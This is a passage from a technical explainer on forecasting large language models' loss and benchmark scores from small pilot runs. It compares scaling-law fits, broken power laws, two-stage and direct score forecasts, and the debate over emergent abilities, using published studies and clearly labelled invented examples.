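The curves agree at both ends of the pilot range and differ by only 0.005 in the middle. Slightly poor tuning or random variation between runs with the same settings could hide a difference that small. At 1,000 times the largest pilot, the curves are 0.035 apart. If Curve A is right, a developer counting on B's loss of 1.843 would need about 4.3 times the planned compute to reach it.

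The two curves are hard to tell apart because a higher floor and a steeper exponent nearly cancel each other out over a short range. Curve A has less loss above its floor than Curve B, but it sheds a larger share of that loss with each tenfold increase in compute. Only curvature distinguishes the two, and both curve very little over a 100-fold range of compute. Farther out, Curve A flattens towards its floor sooner, and the gap between the curves widens towards 0.10, the difference between their floors. An error in the exponent alone matters less, because it affects only the loss above the floor, which shrinks as compute grows. If Curve A's floor were known exactly, the error in predicted loss from a slightly wrong exponent would peak at around 800 times the compute of the largest pilot and then decline.

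The Delphi runs show the same pattern. The most accurate method in *Meta Models* uses a general-purpose prediction model to correct the errors of a Chinchilla fit. When *Meta Models* held out one pilot budget at a time and predicted it from the others, the average error was 0.004. Beyond the pilot range, the error was 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. The last figure comes from a single run, but a developer who judged the method by its error within the pilot range would have been badly overconfident.

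Leaving out the floor makes the forecast much worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two formulas, one with a floor and one without, to five small Pythia models and predicted the loss of larger ones on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Without a floor, the prediction for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 too low. Adding a floor cut the average error on the held-out models from 22% to 5.9%. For a second set of Pythia models, whose training text had fewer duplicates, the average error with a floor was 10.2%. Both errors are still large for a loss forecast.

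Extrapolation errors can look small when they are reported on a logarithmic scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and tested it on models 2 to 20 times as large, including some trained on repeated data. The typical error in the logarithm of the loss rose from 0.048 on the fitted runs to 0.079 on the new ones, which the paper describes as clean transfer. For a model with a loss of 3, an error of 0.079 in the logarithm is an error of about 0.24 in the loss itself. That may be accurate enough for comparing training plans, the paper's main purpose, but it is far too imprecise for forecasting the loss of a frontier model.

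A forecast would show its uncertainty better if it reported every curve that the pilots allow. Most fitting methods give a single best estimate, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out. *Ambiguous Fits* instead looks for all the combinations of constants whose fitting error is within a chosen margin of the minimum. In the invented case, these would include both A and B, and the forecast at 1,000 times the compute would be a range at least 0.035 wide. The best way to narrow that range is to train one more pilot at ten times the compute of the largest, where the curves differ by 0.010, twice their biggest difference within the original pilots' compute range.

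### Changes that shift the curve

So far we have assumed that the large model is a scaled-up copy of the pilots. In practice, developers change things even when they keep the same data and training objective. Most commonly, they train a smaller model for longer. A model with fewer parameters costs less to run, which matters more than training efficiency if many people will use it.

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI tested most changes to its large language model's architecture at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but that its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000. The corrected Chinchilla fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how such a shift affects loss. With 10^24 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a model has about 91 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.959. With the same compute and 500 tokens per parameter, it is a fifth of that size, about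 18 billion parameters, and has a predicted loss of 1.984. A developer who extended a curve from pilots at 20 tokens per parameter to a large run at 500 would therefore predict a loss about 0.025 too low. A run at 20 tokens per parameter could match the smaller model's loss with 40% of the compute.

A law with separate terms for parameters and tokens can allow for this if the pilots cover the relevant ratios, though its accuracy may still vary between them. *Skaling* tested several laws on 112 runs with more compute than those used in the fit. The standard formula, which adds the two terms, was least accurate near the best ratio, where its average error was 3.47%. The error of a formula in which size and data interact stayed below 0.9% at every ratio. Near the best ratio, an ordinary power law fitted at one fixed ratio was the most accurate, with an error of 0.77%. A forecaster who knows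 the ratio of the final run can therefore do well by training the pilots at that ratio, but the resulting curve cannot show whether another ratio would have been better.

Numerical precision is the number of bits the hardware uses to represent each number. Delphi's models used 16-bit arithmetic and kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. Chips can generally perform more operations per second with fewer bits, so a developer may want to lower the precision for the most expensive run. A run of 10^23 operations sits at the same point on the compute axis at any precision, but coarser rounding can raise the model's loss. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, successfully extrapolated results for models with reduced precision, which suggests that the effect can be regular enough to forecast. But that is slim evidence for assuming a constant penalty, so it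 is safer to make the switch at several pilot sizes and fit a new curve.

Changing the batch size also breaks the standard formula's assumptions, because the formula contains only parameters and tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li, 2026) replaces the token count with batch size and number of updates. This version predicted held-out losses better than the Chinchilla formula and can compare runs that reach the same token count with different batch sizes.

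A new architecture or optimiser may need an entirely new curve. Microsoft AI trains each candidate design at a series of sizes, which it calls a scaling ladder, and asks how much compute the existing design would need to reach the same loss. One candidate used mixture-of-experts in every layer instead of every other layer. The existing design needed 94% as many operations to match its loss, so a loss curve plotted against compute would have shown the two as almost equal. But the existing design needed only 73% as much training time.

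### Scale-dependent algorithms

Developers often summarise an improvement as a single multiplier. A method that is "twice as efficient", for example, needs half the compute to reach the same loss. For some methods, the multiplier changes with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, where a mixture-of-experts model might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

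A small difference in exponents is enough to produce such a change. Suppose that both methods follow power laws with the same floor, with exponent α₁ for the old method and α₂ for the new one. Setting their losses equal gives a multiplier proportional to C^(α₂/α₁ − 1), where C is the compute used by the new method. If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is constant. If α₁ is 0.090 and α₂ is 0.100, it grows by 29% for every tenfold increase in compute, so an advantage of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP becomes about 4 at 10^25. If the new method has the smaller exponent, its advantage shrinks, and beyond some amount of compute the old method is better. Pilot runs can easily miss a difference of 0.010, since curves with exponents of 0.150 and 0.131 were almost indistinguishable in the earlier example.

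An earlier analysis estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in the small experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for a factor of less than 100. To see whether scale explained the difference, they trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the lower loss of 4.4.

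Most of the other changes gave roughly the same benefit at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without later refinements to the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, and its loss fell at almost the same rate as a modern transformer's. Replacing the older SGD optimiser with Adam also gave a roughly constant benefit. Small experiments are therefore a fair guide to how much changes like these will help in a large run.

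The team then extended the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, adopting the Chinchilla split between parameters and tokens contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributed a factor of 2.6.

These figures come from the kind of long extrapolation that the team warns about. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the team subtracted the same assumed floor of 1.9 from both architectures' losses. They acknowledge that the multiplier is sensitive to the LSTM exponent and that better tuning might narrow the gap. The measured increase from 7.9 to 29 gives good support for scale dependence, but the factor of 352 is much less certain.

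Microsoft AI says that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often diminish as compute increases, so it tests them at increasing scales before adopting them. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite risk, that a method may hurt small models but help large ones. Developers who test ideas only at small scale would reject such a method.

Scale dependence complicates forecasts that assume algorithms will keep improving at their past rate. If past gains came partly from using existing methods with more compute, they should slow when compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests instead that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected large runs, and that under a fixed budget they might look for methods that make better use of small ones. Davidson proposes training models with this year's methods and last year's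 compute, then comparing the result with last year's curve to isolate the gain from the methods alone.

### Broken power laws

Sometimes the slope of a single method changes partway along the curve. Caballero and colleagues describe such cases with a broken power law, which joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or another error measure, x is the compute, data or model size, and a is the floor. The break is at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the bracket shrinks in proportion to x^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁.

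In tests by Caballero and colleagues, this formula gave the most accurate extrapolation on 75% of language tasks, while the next-best formula was the most accurate on 10%. Much of the advantage came from predicting test scores rather than loss. On five curves for language-model loss, an ordinary power law with a floor had errors of 0.03% to 0.17%, and the broken version had errors of 0.04% to 0.10%. The added flexibility is also a drawback, because each break adds three constants, and a formula with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve. Caballero and colleagues suggest leaving the largest few pilot runs out of the fit and choosing the number of breaks that predicts them best.

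A gradual bend begins to show well before it is complete. With f = 1 and c₁ = 0.5, the loss above the floor is already 5% below the original power law at a tenth of the break point and 18% below it at half. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* used such curvature in DeepMind's Chinchilla data. It fitted formulas to 221 runs with models of up to 4 billion parameters and used them to predict 24 larger runs. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a formula that allowed the line to curve on logarithmic axes.

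A sharp break is almost undetectable in advance. If f is 0.1 instead of 1, the loss above the floor halfway to the break differs from the original power law by about 0.005%, which is too small to detect with any realistic set of pilot runs. Since d and c₁ have practically no effect on the curve below the break, countless values of both fit the data equally well, including values that amount to no break.

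Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this with small transformers that learned to add four-digit numbers. The error began falling much more steeply at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, even though they averaged over more than a thousand runs at each dataset size. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had unlimited runs, and still needed data up to about 415 examples, so repeating the small runs more times would not have helped.

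## Turning predicted loss into predicted test scores

A predicted loss of 1.88 means little outside the laboratory, so most forecasters want to convert it into a test score. The two-stage route predicts loss from compute and then the score from the loss. The direct route fits a curve of scores against compute, without using loss. OpenAI used the direct route to forecast GPT-4's coding results. Either way, the forecast usually covers only the base model's score, before any post-training.

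### From loss to score

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the two-stage route the traditional approach. Its first stage is the loss forecast already described. For the second stage, the developer plots the pilot models' scores against their losses and fits another curve. On a multiple-choice test this is usually an S-shaped (logistic) curve, because weak models score no better than chance and strong ones level off near 100%. An invented test with four answers per question might follow

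accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(10(L − 1.90)))

Guessing gives a score of 25%. A model with a loss of 1.90 scores 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The factor of 10 sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. The next table applies this formula to Curves A and B, the two loss curves that fitted the same invented pilot runs almost equally well. Compute is again given as a multiple of the largest pilot run's compute.

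| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from Curve A | 29% | 38% | 53% | 67% | 76% |
| Accuracy from Curve B | 29% | 39% | 57% | 73% | 83% |
| Gap in points | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

At 1,000 times the compute, the losses are 1.877 and 1.843. That difference of 0.034 becomes six points of accuracy, because near the middle of the S-curve each 0.01 of loss changes accuracy by almost two points.

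The second curve is uncertain too. The invented pilots score between 25% and 29%, so they cover only the flat bottom of the S. Suppose the true steepness is 8 instead of 10 and the midpoint is 1.825 instead of 1.90. Over the pilots' range, the two S-curves differ by at most 0.3 points, which is less than the random error on a test with 14,000 questions. But at a loss of 1.877, the true curve gives 55% instead of 67%, so even a perfect loss forecast would leave the score uncertain by 12 points.

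Existing stronger models can help fit the second curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tried this on Marin's Delphi models, using other developers' models that scored higher than the largest Delphi model. The S-curve then fitted well, but when the test held out enough of the larger Delphi models, the loss forecast became inaccurate, which made the score forecast inaccurate too. A developer building the world's strongest model can't use this method because no stronger models exist.

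### Forecasting an average over many tests

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, forecast the average error rate on 17 tests. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They used 5 to 640 training tokens per parameter, which for many models was far above the compute-optimal ratio of about 20.

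For the second stage they used an exponential:

error rate = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ set how quickly the rate falls as loss improves. The exponential has almost the same shape as the bottom of an S-curve, but it doesn't level off as scores approach 100%. In the invented test, an exponential that matched the pilots would predict a perfect score at a loss of 1.90, where the S-curve gives 62.5%. The exponential is reliable only while scores are well short of their ceiling.

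Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss curve to five small models, added a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the second stage, and then forecast two larger runs. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, which took about 24 times as much compute as the largest model used in the fits, the predicted average error rate was off by 0.05% of its actual value. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, it was off by 3.6%. The loss forecasts for both runs were off by 0.7%.

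The 0.05% error was partly luck. The same method missed by 0.14% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the second text collection and by 2.94% for one trained on the third. Without the extra 1.4-billion-parameter pilot model, the 0.05% error rose to 10.64%. The smaller models were enough to fit the loss curve, but they scored too low to show how loss translates into correct answers.

The relationship held among models trained on the same data, but it is weaker across pipelines. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with identical pretraining loss had substantially different test scores. A second-stage curve fitted to one developer's models may not work for another's.

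### Forecasting single tests

Meta's Llama 3 report (2024) used the two-stage method for one test, ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. It used the loss on the text of the correct answer instead of general loss, predicting that loss from compute and then converting it to accuracy with an S-curve. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method requires first training many small models to find the best model size for each compute budget.

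Their own method instead uses a fixed "ladder" of 16 pilots in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. The targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest pilot, respectively. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets combined.

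The first stage fits the Chinchilla formula, which has separate terms for parameters and tokens, to the loss per byte of the correct answer. The second fits an S-curve from that loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints saved during the pilot runs. Bhagia and colleagues also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, which keeps the top of the curve from drifting when the pilot models are too weak to show where it should be.

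On average, the forecasts missed by 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. They were within about 2 points on four of the eight tests: MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues), PIQA (physical common sense) and Social IQa (social situations). The next table shows the results for the smaller target and the effect of a loss error of 0.01 at the steepest part of each fitted S-curve.

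| Test | Error in predicted loss | Effect of 0.01 of loss, in points | Error in predicted accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 1.2 | 10.4 |

An error in predicted loss causes a larger error in predicted accuracy when the curve relating the two is steeper. CommonsenseQA has the flattest curve, so a loss error of almost 12% changed its predicted accuracy by only three points. HellaSwag's curve is more than four times as steep, and its accuracy forecast worked because the loss prediction was excellent. OpenBookQA's loss forecast was good, but the S-curve used in the second stage was off by 8.2% even with the model's true loss. Social IQa's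 accuracy forecast was off by 4.7% with the true loss but only 2.0% with the predicted loss, because the errors in the two stages happened to partly cancel.

Accuracy is hard to predict from the loss on the correct answer partly because that loss doesn't account for the wrong answers. In the format Bhagia and colleagues used, the answer with the lowest loss counts as the model's choice, so if the loss falls equally on all four answers, accuracy stays the same. They also tried a measure that includes the wrong answers, and it predicted accuracy better when they knew its true value. But its values fell in a narrow range. On PIQA, 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy, so for the larger target an error of 0.6% in the first stage grew to 2.9% in the predicted accuracy. On MMLU the forecasts missed by 9 to 10 points.

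Ordinary loss on general web text did surprisingly well, missing by roughly 3 points on average over both targets and all eight tests, compared with 4 for the loss on correct answers. This was mainly because it was much more accurate on the two ARC tests. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the loss on correct answers, because it was more accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because they suspect that the web text happened to cover similar subjects to some of the tests. Their preference is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from two target models.

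They also proposed using how much a pilot's loss on a test fluctuates between its last ten checkpoints as a warning sign of bad forecasts. Over ten tests, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second stage for the smaller target. The same figures give a correlation of only about 0.3 with the error of the complete forecast. A noisy loss is a reason to doubt a forecast, but ARC-Challenge had the worst forecast despite a fairly steady loss.

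The same ladder gave forecasts within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa for a 32-billion-parameter model, which took almost 600 times as much compute as the largest pilot. Errors on the less predictable tests were larger than before. The ladder failed completely when models had to answer with a letter, A to D, because small models only guess in that format. The team needed checkpoints from the target runs to forecast those scores, up to halfway through training for the smaller target model.

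### The direct route

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the second stage does more harm than good, because it amplifies the mistakes of the first. Their group at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They fitted scores on twelve tests straight to compute:

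−log Q = A/C^α

For tests where the model writes its own answer, Q is the accuracy. For multiple-choice tests, Q is the accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding results has the same form, except that it averages the logarithms over problems.

Suppose α is 0.25 and a model scores 40% on a four-choice test, so Q is 0.2. The negative natural logarithm of Q is 1.61. Ten times the compute multiplies this logarithm by 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, which gives 0.91. Q is then 0.40, and accuracy is 55%. Another tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy to 70%. With only two constants, the formula produces an S-shaped curve that starts at chance and flattens towards 100%.

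The team fitted it to runs with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, all at 20 tokens per parameter, and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The error averaged 2.0 points over the twelve tests, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The more flexible broken power law of Caballero and colleagues had an average error of 2.5 points.

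Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct and two-stage routes on their own runs. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-stage route missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They describe these as averages over all their tests. But the direct formula's figure matches its average on five multiple-choice tests, not on all twelve tests, so the comparison probably covers only those five.

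Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two stages into one formula, the average error rose above 30 points, and for CommonsenseQA the fitted formula did not depend on model size at all. Their merged formula had seven constants, estimated from the final scores of 16 pilots, while the Apple team estimated two constants from a much larger set of runs. The two results are compatible because a direct fit works better with fewer constants and more data.

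The studies also extrapolated over very different distances:

| Study | Route | Target's compute relative to largest pilot | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Two-stage | 24 times | Average of 17 tests | 0.05% of the error rate |
| Gadre and colleagues | Two-stage | 32 times | Average of 17 tests | 3.6% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Two-stage | 80 and 200 times | Eight single tests | 4 points on average |
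| Krajewski and colleagues | Direct | Up to 6.7 times | Twelve single tests | 2 points on average |

An error of 2 points at 6.7 times the compute isn't clearly better than an error of 4 points at 200 times. The Apple comparison is strong evidence that the direct route is more accurate for short extrapolations on multiple-choice tests, but none of these studies shows which route is more accurate at 100 times the compute or more.

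The direct formula also needs pilots that do better than guessing. Krajewski and colleagues dropped every run less than 5 points above chance because the scores were too noisy. In the invented example, the largest pilot is only 4 points above chance, so this rule would leave nothing to fit. The basic formula also covers only one ratio of tokens to parameters. A second version, with separate terms for tokens and parameters, had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs. Both versions assume that enough compute leads to a perfect score, but some tests contain mislabelled questions that no model can reliably get "right". The team offers a variant with a maximum score below 100% for such tests.

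### Replacing the formula with a trained network

All these methods assume a particular curve, but as models grow, some test scores rise and then stall, and others fall. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make the forecast instead. They used 9,504 examples of how accuracy on a test changes during training, taken from 144 training runs of public models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

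To forecast a new run, the network takes as input the model's accuracy at checkpoints from the first 20% of training, the amount of compute between those checkpoints, and the probability the model assigned to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It uses individual probabilities because an average would hide which tokens the model has learned to predict. The network then estimates accuracy for the rest of the run, with a range around each estimate.

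Over 66 tests, the forecasts were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for ordinary S-curves. The test runs included models of up to 12 billion parameters and one that was not a pure transformer. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%, which is fairly close. Given the start of two runs, the network correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves.

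The comparison was uneven in both directions. Hu and colleagues gave the S-curves the model's true future loss, which no real forecaster would have. But only the network received the run's early scores. Each S-curve was also fitted to models trained on 24 different datasets, while a developer would normally fit one to a single data mixture. The early scores were a more important input to the network than the token probabilities. According to Hu and colleagues, about 90% of the improvement remained when they removed the token probabilities and gave the network only the accuracy history.

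That dependence on early scores limits the method at the frontier. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP before getting a forecast, so the network could help it decide whether to continue the run but not whether to start it. Outsiders would need checkpoint scores and token probabilities that the leading developers keep private. The network was also trained only on data from small public models, and a frontier model may improve in ways that don't appear in that data. So far the network predicts accuracy on tests with fixed answers, and Hu and colleagues warn that tests where the model writes freely may behave differently.

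### Choosing a route

The two-stage route suits long extrapolations, because loss keeps falling while scores are still at chance. It can use thousands of checkpoints, and when it fails, the developer can find out which stage was wrong. But it needs a loss that tracks the test, and for a test such as writing a working program, it is hard to choose one. Krajewski and colleagues point out that their direct formula avoids this problem because it needs only scores. The direct formula is the better choice if the largest pilot models score well above chance and the target model is not much larger.

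When both forecasts are possible, a developer can make them with little extra work because they use the same pilot runs. If one gives 67% and the other 73%, an honest forecast is a range that covers at least 67% to 73%.

### Why averages are easier to predict

Gadre and colleagues forecast the average across tests accurately, but some of their forecasts for single tests were very poor. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. If a model gets 30% of the answers wrong, a forecast that is off by 80% misses by 24 percentage points. On ARC-Easy, the forecasts were off by 5% to 29%.

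Forecasts of average scores are more accurate mainly because individual forecasts that are too high partly offset those that are too low. If 17 forecasts each miss by about 5 points, independently of one another, their average will typically miss by only 1.2 points. An error in the loss forecast doesn't cancel, because it pushes every predicted score in the same direction.

Averaging scores across tests reduces even that error, because different tests reach the steep part of their S-curves at different losses. Suppose the invented test is one of many, with midpoints spread evenly between losses of 1.50 and 2.30 instead of all at 1.90. The average then rises more gently than any single score, and the gap between Curves A and B at 1,000 times the compute shrinks from six points to about three.

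The number of questions also matters. OpenBookQA has 500, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a random error of about 2.2 percentage points. MMLU has 14,042, which reduces the random error to 0.4 points. MMLU's score is also an average over 57 subjects, and it was among the easiest for Bhagia and colleagues to forecast.

A model can match its predicted average score and still be far stronger or weaker than expected at a particular skill, so a predictable average is less useful to someone who cares about that skill. The choice of tests can also make the forecast look more accurate. Gadre and colleagues included only tests on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points above chance, which excluded the tests for which small models provide the least evidence. They report that adding tests near chance, such as MMLU, does not invalidate their results.

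## Recognising tasks whose scores do not rise smoothly

Most methods for predicting test scores work only if the scores follow a regular curve, but scores often don't. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found such a curve on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%).

### What the 39% counts

The 46 tasks and their scores come from Gadre and colleagues, who had forecast average performance with some success. Lourie and colleagues plotted each task's score against the loss on held-out text. They called a task's scaling predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential.

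The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. On some, scores got worse as loss improved (inverse scaling). On others, they changed direction partway (non-monotonic scaling), scattered widely around a trend (noisy) or showed no trend (trendless). The rest showed "breakthrough" scaling, an S-shaped rise that is hard to extrapolate from its flat start. The paper gives no numerical rule for sorting the tasks, so another reader of the same charts might get a somewhat different percentage.

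The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Many of the tasks outside the 17 that Gadre and colleagues had averaged were probably too hard for models of this size, and a task that shows no clear trend here might show one among larger models.

The trend also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on C4, a collection of web text, with models pretrained on RedPajama, a mixture that includes code. On HellaSwag, both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on a collection of 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversations, the RedPajama models looked better with one validation text and worse with the other, although no model's score had changed. This is likely because training on code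 lowers a model's loss on code without helping much on either test.

A forecaster can't look up a task's type in another study's results, because the type also depends on the test setup. Ten of the tasks also appear in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, which used other prompts and slightly different models. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, and the two versions of the test offered different numbers of answers. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, looked trendless in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left out Social IQa because one version of the testing software had marked the wrong answers as correct.

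Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from only two projects, which may share biases they missed, and that better techniques may make such forecasts reliable. Krajewski and colleagues had more success, but they used one consistent recipe and left out runs that scored close to random guessing, where a trend is hard to see. The 39% figure is a good reason to check each task before forecasting it, but it isn't the probability that a forecast will succeed.

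### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

Breakthrough scaling has caused the most argument. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and gives dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the score rose sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

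A flat curve can be misleading. GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a similar architecture and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3.

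Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. An exact-match test gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token, p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
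|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match score, p^10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes two fewer mistakes per answer, but its exact-match score hardly moves. Raising p to 0.9 removes two more mistakes and adds 32 points. With only 100 questions, a model at 0.5 or 0.6 would more likely than not score zero, which would hide the improvement between them. Widely spaced model sizes exaggerate the effect. Of the four GPT-3 sizes available to Schaeffer and colleagues, the two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap wide enough to make a gradual rise look like a jump.

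A jump of this kind is predictable in principle. If the average loss per token of the correct answer is ℓ, then p is e^(−ℓ) and the exact-match score is e^(−10ℓ). The negative logarithm of the score is 10ℓ, so if ℓ falls as a power law in compute, the negative logarithm does too. OpenAI, and separately Krajewski and colleagues, fitted this formula directly to test scores, which requires pilots that score well enough to measure.

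Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped, but the number of edits needed to correct the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure isn't decisive, because two common metrics would account for many of the jumps anyway. A better test is to rescore the same outputs with a different metric. Google's LaMDA models jumped on several BIG-Bench tests under multiple-choice accuracy, but not under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer.

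The paper does not claim that real jumps are impossible. Wei, Tay and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved while the score was still flat. But they noted that this didn't explain why the scores jumped or help predict where they would jump.

### Jumps that remain under a smoother metric

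Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in scores that remained when they changed the metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight tasks, scores rose from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K.

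For MMLU and C-Eval, the team repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and found the same turning point with both. The Brier score improved before that point, but only to 0.75, which is the score for giving each of four answers a probability of 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). A model that puts all its probability on one answer and is right a quarter of the time has an average Brier score of 1.5. It can halve that score by spreading its probability evenly, without getting better at identifying the correct answer. A smoothly improving Brier score, like LaMDA's, is therefore weaker evidence of growing ability than it seems.

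Du and colleagues checked smooth metrics on only two tests, both multiple-choice, so exact-match scoring may still explain the jump on GSM8K. Their threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own tokeniser and training text. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a cleaner example, a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Some jumps are therefore real, although we can't tell from a specially designed problem how many benchmark jumps have the same cause. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others.

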